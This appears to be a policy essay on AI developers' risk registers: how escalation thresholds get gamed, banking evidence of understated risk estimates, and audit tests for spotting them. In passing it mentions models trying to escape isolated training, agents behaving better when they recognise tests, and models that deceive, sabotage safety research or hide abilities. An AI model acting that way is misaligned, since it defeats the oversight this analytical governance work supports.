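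For D, the developer could remove the agent's route to outside systems. OpenAI's November post describes training frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, while teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. If the invented developer did the same, and independent testers confirmed that no single failure would open a route, D would go back to its owner. The release would cover only testing in that environment. The developer would need a new entry once employees or customers used the agent with an internet connection. A clean record in simulated tests like Astra's wouldn't be enough for release, since an agent may behave better when it recognises a test.

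Some specialists would let a low enough likelihood exempt an entry from escalation. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend sorting AI systems by expected harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, and using numbers wherever possible. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. By those figures, entry C could pass because its estimate is exactly 1%, but entry D would fail.

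This usefully makes a developer say openly how much risk it accepts, and it would work well for harms with a long record. But C's plausible range runs from 0.1% to 10%, so C could fall on either side of the line. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates have error bars too wide to use and recommend detailed scenarios for those risks instead, and C looks like one of them. If evidence narrowed C's range to well below 1%, the case for letting the board release it on likelihood would be much stronger.

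### Too many entries

One objection is that a severity-first rule would send the board too many entries. The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for valves or brakes, because an imaginative person can connect almost any fault in a general-purpose model to a catastrophe. For example, the refund chatbot might anger a customer who runs a power station. Directors who receive 100 such entries will skim them all and be no more likely to notice C than before.

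How much of the board's time such a rule takes depends on the cut-off. Suppose the register has 400 entries and 5% of them, or 20, have an impact of 5. If the board spends 15 minutes on each of these every quarter, it needs five hours. With a much lower cut-off, such as the $10 million in MIL-STD-882E, perhaps 30% of the entries would qualify, and the board would need 30 hours. A billion dollars is therefore a more workable cut-off for a large developer, although even a single death warrants a careful investigation by someone else in the company.

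Merging entries also helps. A team might separately list theft of model weights by phishing, by an employee and through a supplier, but the board can discuss them as one entry because the outcome is the same. Requiring a step-by-step path rules out the power station scenario, since nobody could explain how a wrong refund leads to a blackout.

That filter will sometimes remove a real danger that nobody can yet explain, and thezvi makes this complaint about OpenAI's conditions. The risk manager should keep the rejected entries and reread them once a year, or after an incident that resembles one. If too many entries still get through, the board can order them by expected loss. A catastrophic entry with a poor estimate might then come up later in the meeting, but it would still be on the agenda.

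### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection is that ignoring likelihood invites Pascal's mugging. A severity-first rule actually resists this better than expected loss does.

Suppose someone adds an entry with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of human extinction and values the loss at $10 quadrillion, or 10^16 dollars. The logarithmic score is −9 + 16 = 7, just enough to reach the board. If the person claims the loss is 1,000 times larger because extinction would also prevent all future generations, the score rises to 10 and the entry ranks above C and D. Under the severity-first rule, the impact is 5 in both versions, so exaggerating the harm doesn't get the entry more than its 15 minutes.

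The escalation rule doesn't help the board decide how much to spend, and a director who multiplies likelihood by severity could still spend heavily on a one-in-a-billion scenario. The board should ask how much a precaution would reduce the risk and what evidence supports that figure. For a scenario this unlikely, there is usually no evidence that any particular precaution would help, and the board can accept the risk and record why. Similarly, aircraft regulators don't require a manufacturer to keep reducing the risk of a catastrophic failure once independent safeguards bring it down to about one in a billion per flight hour.

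### Understating the impact

The hardest objection to answer is that owners will start to manipulate impact instead of likelihood. D's owner could get below the trigger by lowering the estimated loss from $2 billion to $900 million. The owner could also split the attack into three entries of $700 million each, or describe a milder scenario and leave out the catastrophic one.

Impact is usually easier than likelihood for someone else to check. A colleague can count the systems an agent could reach and look up what similar outages cost, but has almost nothing to compare with a claimed likelihood of 5% a year. An owner would also have to change the impact figure by more to avoid escalation. C's owner would have to cut the estimated loss to a tenth, whereas under the old rule any likelihood below 20% would have kept C from the board.

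A developer can make it harder to understate impact by having someone outside the owner's team rate it, and by adding up the losses from entries that share a cause. The rule's default also helps, because an owner who can't show that a credible path stops short of $1 billion has to escalate the entry.

Impact is still uncertain. C's $10 billion depends on how much the model would help someone make a weapon, which the developer learns from its own tests. A team that tested the model half-heartedly could report that it gives little help, rate C's impact at 4 and keep it from the board without falsifying any figures.

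## Evidence that risk estimates are bent to pass thresholds

An owner who lowers an estimate to avoid escalation rarely leaves proof of it. If the register lists the theft of the weights (entry C) at a likelihood of 1% a year, the owner might have picked that figure to avoid escalating the entry to the board, honestly believe it, or believe it because it is convenient. A year without a theft is consistent with all three. Banking offers better evidence, because banks make thousands of similar estimates and soon learn how many were too low.

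A bank has to fund part of its lending and trading with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets, and the international Basel rules let large banks use their own models to measure much of that risk. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money when its models give lower risk estimates. The owner of a register entry is in a similar position, because they estimate the risk and are worse off if the estimate is high.

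### Trading losses at 16 banks

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared the trading risk that banks reported with the losses that followed. The banks reported value-at-risk, an amount that a day's trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed the reported figure about 0.63 times a quarter. This rate doesn't depend on how much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure. Frequent breaches therefore suggest that the bank reported too little risk.

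The main sample had 497 quarterly observations from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what accurate reporting would produce. But when a bank began a quarter with unusually little capital (one standard deviation less), it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. Under some simplifying assumptions, such a bank reported about 20% less risk than an honest one would have.

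Begley and his co-authors argue against the innocent explanation that the financial crisis surprised some banks more than others, so that they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. The effect was larger at banks with big trading businesses, which had more to save, and after a fall in a bank's share price, when raising capital is harder. Banks with little capital also raised their reported risk less when markets had recently been volatile, which suggests that they chose less cautious assumptions. However, the effect was concentrated in the quarters of greatest financial stress, when banks were also most likely to be genuinely surprised, so the innocent explanation may account for part of it.

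The study also compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. Regulators put a bank in a green zone if it had no more than four breaches in the past year and in a yellow zone if it had five to nine, which brought more scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Banks on course to stay green averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, while those on course for yellow averaged 2.38. Under-reporting therefore seems to have increased after banks crossed the threshold. Begley and colleagues' explanation is that a yellow bank already faces most of the penalties for being caught, so it has less to lose from another breach than a green bank does.

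Banks with many past breaches may simply have had worse models. The gap remained when the researchers compared only banks close to the line, but the yellow group had just 24 of the 445 observations.

The yellow line penalises banks whose risk estimates turn out too low, so a bank near the line has a reason to report more risk. Most risk registers have no such penalty. A risk owner gets extra work as soon as an estimate crosses the escalation threshold, but may never find out that an estimate was too low.

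### Different estimates for the same borrower

When several banks lend jointly to one company, each bank estimates the probability that the company will default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for such loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it, even though estimates for the same borrower on the same date should be similar.

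Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of default probability. For each percentage point lower a bank's main capital ratio was, its estimate was about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with low and high capital differed by up to one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan, and so the capital it requires, by a third.

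Plosser and Santos found that the banks that under-reported risk appeared to have little capital. This makes their result more convincing, because under-reporting improves a bank's capital ratio and by itself should have made these banks look well capitalised. The pattern held when they compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. These findings count against the explanation that banks with little capital are simply more relaxed about risk. These banks' default estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that the people setting the rates used information that the estimates left out.

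The study can't show whose estimates were right, because it compares the banks' estimates with one another and not with actual defaults. The banks with little capital might have been accurate and the others too cautious. Some banks were also in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the gradual introduction of model-based capital rules in Germany from 2007. Supervisors approved the new models one loan portfolio at a time, so for a while two banks could lend to the same company and each estimate its default risk, but only one bank's estimate determined how much capital that bank had to hold. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them.

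Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates with actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76%. Estimates that had no effect on capital did not have the same downward bias. The gap was also widest where a lower estimate would save the most, such as at banks short of capital.

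As a rough guide, a bias of this size could keep an entry just above the threshold from reaching the board, but not one far above it. If an honest estimate for the agent that attacks outside systems (entry D) were 25% a year, D would score 15 and go to the board. If its owner lowered the estimate as much as the German banks did, the estimate would fall to between 18% and 19.5%, and the score would drop to 10. With an honest estimate of 40%, D would still go to the board after the same reduction.

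### Manipulation, optimism and convenient models

The German result is hard to explain by optimism alone. An optimist should be about equally optimistic whether or not anything depends on the estimate, but the estimates for the same company differed with the consequences for the bank. Banks also charged at least as much interest on the loans with artificially low default estimates, which suggests that they knew these loans were not especially safe.

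But the German data do not fit a simple explanation of fraud either, because banks did not significantly lower their default estimates when existing loans moved to the new rules. Estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans issued in the year after the reform than for those issued in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010.

Behn and his co-authors compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Many of these banks had more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters between them. A bank could get low risk estimates without anyone entering a false figure, by tending to choose and keep the models that produced them. Consistent with this, the mismatch between capital and losses was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate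 more quantities themselves.

The same thing could happen in a register without anyone lying. Suppose D's owner tries three reasonable methods and gets likelihoods of 12%, 18% and 30%. The owner looks hard for faults in the method that gave 30%, finds one and drops the method. If the method had given 10%, the owner might never have looked. The fault may be real, but estimates made this way are still too low on average because only unwelcome results are checked so closely.

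Asking whether an estimate reflects manipulation or optimism is therefore slightly misleading, because the estimate can be equally wrong either way. Intent still matters when a company decides whether to discipline someone. Better data may correct honest optimism, but it will do less about selective choices, because an owner can be selective about new data too. The developer also needs someone with nothing to gain from a low score to check the estimate.

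### The Space Shuttle and the Nimrod

A bank soon has hundreds of defaults to compare with its estimates. Engineers who estimate the risk of a rare disaster may have no past disasters to compare with theirs, so their estimates can end up much further from the evidence.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68.

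Management had evidence that should have made it doubt its estimate. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail about 1 time in 50, and perhaps slightly less than 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no people on board, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have treated a safety requirement as an estimate. Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

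He offered two explanations for the low figure but did not claim to know which was true. NASA might have wanted to reassure the government so that its funding would continue, or its managers might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

A Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The danger was already in the aircraft's hazard log. BAE Systems, the contractor that prepared the safety case, had left many of the hazards open or unclassified, and a Ministry of Defence team later had to resolve them. The team treated the duct fire as catastrophic but improbable, which made the risk count as tolerable.

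According to the review, this was plainly wrong. People on the project widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. That assumption made "improbable" the natural entry for any severe hazard, whatever the evidence about the particular duct. Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case a story of incompetence, complacency and cynicism, which covers both honest error and something worse. But he criticised BAE's honesty mainly over how much unfinished work it had disclosed, not over anyone choosing a probability to meet a threshold.

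Investigators looked closely at these two cases because people died, so the cases are not evidence of how common such estimates are. But they show that an organisation can keep a risk estimate 1,000 times lower than its engineers' when nothing in its daily work contradicts it.

### What AI developers publish

Outsiders can't repeat the banking studies with AI developers because the developers publish hardly any estimates to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted areas. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers risk tolerances and thresholds.

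| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **17%** |

None of the 12 publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could occur. Cohere, which has the lowest overall score, rates the likelihood of various harms from low to very high but doesn't connect these ratings to risk models.

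None of the developers states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI gives figures for severe harm, but neither framework gives an acceptable probability for such harm. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds on capabilities or other signs of risk. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

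A developer can pass a threshold without lowering its risk estimate, either by deciding afterwards what vague wording means or by changing the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer included them. The order of events is suspicious, but it doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds, which may have turned out to be poor measures of danger.

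The scores measure what a company has written down, not what it does, so a careful developer with a brief framework would score badly. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and the criteria come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Anthropic has since replaced the assessed policy. Other assessments also rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5%. But the lack of published likelihoods doesn't depend on how anyone weighted the criteria.

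### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 concerned whether a threshold applied. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company's framework also required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

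*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy on indirect tests and that internal experts agreed with that result.

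Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

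OpenAI handled doubt differently in its cyber and autonomy judgements. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and resolved the remaining doubt on the side of caution. For autonomy, it acknowledged that it had no definitive test, but accepted the lack of a positive result as enough. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

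The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI made this choice to avoid the safeguards, although the choice looks convenient. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, so if it had only wanted to avoid work, it could have declined to treat the model as High. Its experts may also have had good reasons for their view of the model's autonomy that outsiders haven't seen.

The disagreement mattered legally because California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but add that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards,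 this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

### How far this applies to AI registers

The evidence about AI developers comes from published frameworks and a dispute over the wording of a rule. It includes no likelihood scores from a working register, so it can't show how often owners lower them. The banking studies can't show how often people distort estimates either, because they measure only the average bias. They are good evidence that people estimate less risk when a high estimate would disadvantage them, but weaker evidence that estimates cluster just below a threshold, because the capital a bank must hold rises gradually with its default estimates.

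The bias may well be larger in an AI register. Plosser and Santos found more bias where outsiders had less information, and Behn and his co-authors found more where banks had more discretion. An owner estimating the chance that model weights will be stolen has wide discretion and almost no data that could prove the estimate wrong. The German banks also needed supervisors to approve their models, whereas a register's owner may not need anyone's approval.

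Risk owners at an AI developer might have less incentive than banks to keep their estimates below a threshold. If escalation means only a 15-minute discussion, an owner has little reason to avoid it, and some owners want the board's attention because it could bring them a larger budget. The pressure to stay below the threshold would be much stronger if escalation could delay a product launch. A developer can't assume that its owners behave like banks without knowing how a high score affects them.

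In the invented register, the owner of entry C has no need to bend an estimate, because the scoring method already keeps the theft from reaching the board. The logarithmic scores would send C to the board, but they would also give the owner a reason to write 0.09%, just under the new break-even likelihood. Nobody could confirm or refute that figure from the developer's records.

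## How auditors test for likelihoods set below a threshold

An auditor can check how the owner arrived at a likelihood of 0.09% a year, even when no thefts have happened to compare it with. Seven tests can show that a low likelihood has little support, or that likelihoods across a register fall suspiciously often just below the escalation threshold. An entry or a register can fail any of these tests for innocent reasons, and the auditor should look into those before reporting anything.

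| Test | What the auditor needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Dated drafts and evidence | A rating falls below the threshold with no new evidence |
| Break-even likelihood | The scale and the owner's evidence | The evidence doesn't exclude the likelihood at which the entry would escalate |
| Pile-up | Ratings for the whole register | Entries collect just below the threshold and move when it moves |
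| Blind re-scoring | Descriptions, evidence and a panel | Owners rate catastrophic entries lower than the panel does, but not ordinary ones |
| Reference class | Counts of similar past events | The estimate is far below past frequency, with no explanation |
| Splitting | Entries grouped by outcome | Entries that escape separately would escalate together |
| Safeguard credit | Test results for the safeguards, separately and together | The owner multiplies failure rates without evidence of independence |

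The examples use the invented register's original scores, with a board threshold of 12, unless they mention the logarithmic scores. The audit results are also invented.

### Version history

The auditor collects every saved version of the register, lists the entries whose scores crossed the threshold between versions, and puts those changes and any new evidence on one timeline.

Suppose the first draft gave entry D, the agent that attacks outside systems, a likelihood rating of 3 and a score of 15. A month later, the version that the team sent for release approval gave it a 2 and a score of 10, so D no longer went to the board. If the estimate fell from 25% a year to 5%, something should have removed four fifths of the risk in that month. A new barrier between the agent and the internet might have done so, and the team would have an installation date and test results for it. A month without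 an attack would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the chance of such a month is 97.6% at 25% a year and 99.6% at 5%.

The change may still be innocent. The first rating might have been a placeholder, or the owner might have misread the scale and a colleague corrected the rating. A comment or email from the time would be better evidence for either explanation than the owner's memory.

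The auditor should also find out whether the team re-examined only the entries above the threshold. Selective checking would make the register as a whole understate risk, even if every correction was right.

Auditors can also check whether the threshold or the scale has changed. If the developer had raised the threshold from 12 to 16, entry D would have stayed off the board's agenda with its original score of 15, without any change to its likelihood.

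### Break-even likelihood

For an entry with an impact of 5, such as D, the break-even likelihood is 20% a year. The auditor asks whether the owner's evidence rules out a likelihood that high.

Entry D fails the test because its plausible range runs up to 25%. Entry C, the theft of the weights, passes because its range stops at 10%. Under the logarithmic scores, however, C's break-even likelihood is 0.1%, the bottom of its range, so C would go to the board at almost any plausible likelihood.

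A long record without a catastrophe could rule out a likelihood of 20%. If that were D's true annual likelihood, the chance of 14 years without a catastrophe would be only 4.4% (0.8^14). No developer has run such agents for 14 years, but five similar developers with three years each would have 15 between them. The owner would then have to argue that the earlier years are a fair guide to the next one, which is difficult when the agents have become much more capable.

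Failing this test is not by itself a sign of bias, because most catastrophic entries have wide ranges and an honest owner who has to write down one figure will often pick one below the break-even likelihood. But a failure means the evidence doesn't determine who should see the entry, which is a good reason to let the board decide.

### Pile-up below the threshold

If owners lower their estimates to avoid escalation, entries should collect at the highest likelihood that keeps the score below the threshold. That likelihood is 2 for entries with an impact of 5, and 3 for those with an impact of 3. Entries with an impact of 2 are a useful comparison because their owners gain nothing by lowering the likelihood. Even a likelihood of 5 gives these entries a score of only 10, which is too low for escalation to the board.

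Suppose a larger register contains these entries:

| Impact | Likelihood 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Highest likelihood that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 30 | 62 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 38 | 46 | 34 | 14 | 5 |

At an impact of 3, the count falls from 62 entries just below the likelihood that would send them to the board to 10 at that likelihood. At an impact of 2, the same step in likelihood lowers the count only from 46 to 34. If both groups followed the same pattern, the 72 impact-3 entries on either side of the threshold would split about 41 to 31, and chance alone would almost never produce a split of 62 to 10.

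The catastrophic entries are weaker evidence, though their split looks just as bad, with 12 below the line and 2 above it. Severe risks really are rarer, and there are only 14 of these entries. If an honest owner would give three quarters of them a likelihood of 2, a split of 12 to 2 or worse would still come up 28% of the time. A register as small as the invented one, with two catastrophic entries, can't support this test.

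A change of threshold gives much better evidence. If the developer lowers the threshold from 12 to 10, entries with an impact of 5 stay below it only at a likelihood of 1, but nothing changes for entries with an impact of 3. Suppose that at the next review most of the 12 catastrophic entries drop from a likelihood of 2 to 1, while the impact-3 entries keep their scores. Changing who reads an entry doesn't make the risk less likely, so the threshold probably influenced the scores. The remaining innocent explanation is that the team added safeguards or examined those entries more closely at the same time, which the version history should show.

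When owners have recorded percentages, auditors can learn more from those than from ratings. People tend to write 10%, 15% or 20%, so several entries at 18% and 19% would be odd. Under a severity-first rule, the auditor would look for losses just under $1 billion instead.

### Blind re-scoring

One test uses a panel that doesn't know the threshold and so has no reason to stay below it. The auditor gives the panel each entry's description and evidence, without the owner's rating, asks for a likelihood as a percentage, and converts that percentage into a rating. Outsiders are better panelists than employees, who probably know the threshold. The panel should get ordinary entries mixed in with the catastrophic ones.

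Suppose the owners' estimates are lower than the panel's for 10 of 12 catastrophic entries and higher for the other 2. A sign test compares this with tossing a coin. If owners were equally likely to be above or below the panel, there would be 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely patterns, and 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 of them would have the owner lower on at least 10 entries:

p = 79 ÷ 4,096 = 0.019

A result this lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The test is one-sided because the auditor decided in advance to look only for low estimates. It excludes entries where the owner and the panel agree exactly.

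Auditors can use the ordinary entries to check whether the owners are more optimistic than the panel about everything. If owners give lower likelihoods than the panel on 33 of 40 ordinary entries, the proportion is about the same as for the catastrophic ones, and the threshold probably explains little of the gap. If they are lower on 21 of 40, the gap is mostly confined to catastrophes. Even then, the evidence is weaker than 0.019 suggests, because a difference at least this large would turn up about 5% of the time if owners had the same tendency on both kinds of entry.

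The coin-tossing comparison also assumes that the 12 entries are independent. If one person owns them all, or they all depend on the same claim about network security, the auditor may have counted one disagreement several times. Testing many teams separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tested ten honest teams with a 5% cut-off, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one failing.

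The hardest innocent explanation to exclude is that the panel is too pessimistic about catastrophes in particular, as specialists may be. Comparing ordinary entries doesn't test this, so auditors could look for the same owner's estimate of the same risk in a document where a low figure brought no advantage. The German banking study had this kind of comparison, because only some banks' estimates for a company affected their capital. In an AI developer, the owner of C might have written "10% a year" in a request for more security staff and "1% a year" in the register. The two figures can't both be right, although the owner had a reason to exaggerate the first.

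### Running the panel

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting estimates and recording the reasoning behind them. It is a better way to re-score a register than asking a few colleagues what they think, because it limits the tendency of the most senior or most confident person to set the answer.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that developers could use for catastrophic risks. They favoured techniques that can handle unlikely but very harmful events. One of those they "strongly" recommend is the Delphi method, the anonymous survey in rounds that Saeri and colleagues used. They say its advantages are that it combines different viewpoints, can produce numbers, and lets people take part remotely and anonymously. Anonymity is especially useful in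 an audit if some panellists work for the developer and would otherwise have to contradict a manager.

For D, a panel could work like this:

1. The auditor writes a question that fixes the event, the harm and the period: "What is the chance that, in the next 12 months, an agent under test does more than $1 billion of damage to outside systems?"
2. The auditor, not the owner, puts together the evidence, and removes the owner's estimate and any mention of the threshold.
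3. Each expert writes down a low, a best and a high estimate alone, with reasons.
4. The auditor circulates the answers without names, and the experts can revise theirs.
5. The auditor keeps both rounds and reports the middle estimate and the spread.

The experts' first-round estimates are the ones to compare with the risk owner's figure, because by the second round the experts have seen one another's answers and their agreement is weaker evidence.

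Suppose six experts give first-round estimates of 4%, 8%, 12%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The owner's 5% is lower than five of the six, so D counts as one of the ten low entries in the sign test. But the panel's median is 16%, which still gives a likelihood of 2 and a score of 10. The auditor should report that the owner's estimate looks too low, that correcting it to the median wouldn't send D to the board, and that half of the panel put D at or above its break-even likelihood.

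A panel can't supply the true likelihood, and the two large surveys described earlier show how far experts can disagree. Koessler and Schuett say the techniques they reviewed are not sufficient for catastrophic AI risks, and that developers also need to test directly what their models can do.

### Reference class

A reference class is a set of comparable past cases from which the auditor can take a frequency. The 2026 incidents are a reference class for the first half of D. Suppose the developer's records and those incidents suggest that its agents get into outside systems about once a year. An estimate of 5% for D then implies that at most about one such breach in 20 becomes catastrophic. The share could be lower because D might also happen in ways that the frequency doesn't cover.

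The owner may never have thought about the one in 20, so the auditor should ask what supports it. The rule of three gives a rough answer, and the table uses the exact calculation.

| Separate breaches, none of them catastrophic | Highest share that could be catastrophic, at 95% confidence | Consequence for D at one breach a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | The record doesn't exclude the 20% break-even likelihood |
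| 14 | 19% | It just excludes 20%, but doesn't support 5% |
| 60 | 5% | It supports 5% |

With 14 breaches, the owner could defend leaving D below the threshold without being able to defend the figure of 5%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a separate breach. Agents got into hundreds of systems in 2026 with no known loss above $1 billion. If each system counted separately, the record would easily support a likelihood of 5%. But those systems were breached in a much smaller number of incidents, and 50 servers breached through one flaw provide about as much evidence as one. If there were only about ten separate incidents, the record doesn't rule out a likelihood of 20%.

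The owner might have good reasons for a figure below the past frequency. Perhaps the developer has since cut its agents off from the internet, or no longer runs the tests of hacking ability in which most of the earlier breaches happened. There are also reasons for a higher figure, since agents are getting more capable and the count leaves out any breach that nobody noticed.

An owner can also get a low likelihood by choosing a reference class that produces one. For example, "catastrophic attacks by our own agents" has a frequency of zero, and "all computer intrusions" contains very few catastrophes. The auditor should try two or three reasonable classes and report the range of estimates. If the owner's estimate is below that range and the owner can't explain why, the estimate needs correcting.

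### Splitting

Suppose the theft of the weights appears as four entries: theft by phishing, by an employee, through a supplier and by physical break-in. The owner puts each at 1.5% a year. All four get a likelihood of 1 and a score of 5. If they are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^4 = 5.9%

As a single entry, the theft would get a likelihood of 2 and a score of 10, which still doesn't reach the board. It would take 15 such entries to pass 20%. Splitting is more effective when each entry is just below 20%. Two entries at 19% each score 10 and don't reach the board, but together they come to 34% and score 15. Splitting also works under the logarithmic scores. Four routes to a $10 billion theft at 0.09% a year each have an expected loss of $9 million, just under the $10 million threshold, but their total is $36 million.

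To find split entries, the auditor starts from each catastrophic outcome and works backwards through its causes. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method for this, in which people diagram the causes by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" The auditor then groups the entries that lead to the same outcome and combines their likelihoods.

The combined likelihood of the four thefts, each put at 1.5%, depends on how the entries are related. If no two could happen in the same year, the total is 6%. If all four describe the same group of thieves, who would succeed by every route or by none, the total is 1.5%. An auditor who can't tell how the entries are related should report the range from 1.5% to 6%.

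Splitting an entry can be sensible. The security team handles phishing and the personnel department handles disloyal employees, so each needs its own plan. The developer can keep the separate entries and add a parent entry for the theft as a whole, whose score determines who sees it. Splitting looks more suspicious if the version history shows that one entry above the threshold became several below it, with the same people in charge of all of them.

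### Safeguard credit

Owners often get from a high inherent risk to a low residual one by multiplying. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 10% get past the first, 10% of those get past the second, and 10% of the rest get past the third:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three fail together, perhaps because one administrator's password can switch them all off. The share of attacks that succeed becomes:

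0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 5.1%

With the common failure, all three safeguards are about 50 times as likely to fail together. Suppose C's owner starts from a 20% yearly chance of a serious attempt. If the safeguards were independent, the likelihood of theft would be 0.02% a year and the expected loss $2 million, which is below the logarithmic threshold. With the common failure, the likelihood would be about 1% and the expected loss about $100 million, well above the threshold. C would stay below it only if the chance of all three safeguards failing together were under about 0.4%, and an owner is unlikely to have evidence strong enough to show that.

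The auditor can begin by listing the accounts, suppliers, software and staff that each safeguard depends on. A bow tie diagram, which Koessler and Schuett also recommend, shows a risk's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the controls that should interrupt each path. This makes it easier to see when several paths depend on the same control. They also suggest cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how much more likely one event makes another.

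Testing the safeguards together is better still. If 100 of 1,000 simulated attacks get through the first safeguard, the auditor needs to know how many of them the second one stops. These are the more skilful attacks, so a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks in general might stop only 40 of them.

Signatories to the European Commission's Code of Practice should already have some of this evidence for their models' safety measures. Appendix 3.3 requires them to test a measure more broadly and deeply the more they rely on it to accept a risk, including against people trying to get around it. Their report on each model must also compare the risks it poses when safeguards are in place with what it can do when testers bring out its full abilities. An auditor can look in that comparison for the credit the owner has claimed for the safeguards.

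Giving safeguards too much credit is often an honest mistake, because multiplying their failure rates is the obvious method and each rate may be accurate. The mistake is more suspicious if the same team allows for safeguards failing together when it estimates outages but not when it estimates theft.

### What an auditor can conclude about intent

Most of the owners a test flags may be honest. Suppose 10 out of 100 owners deliberately lower their estimates, and a test flags 80% of them and 20% of the honest owners. It flags 8 dishonest owners and 18 honest ones, so more than two thirds of those flagged are honest.

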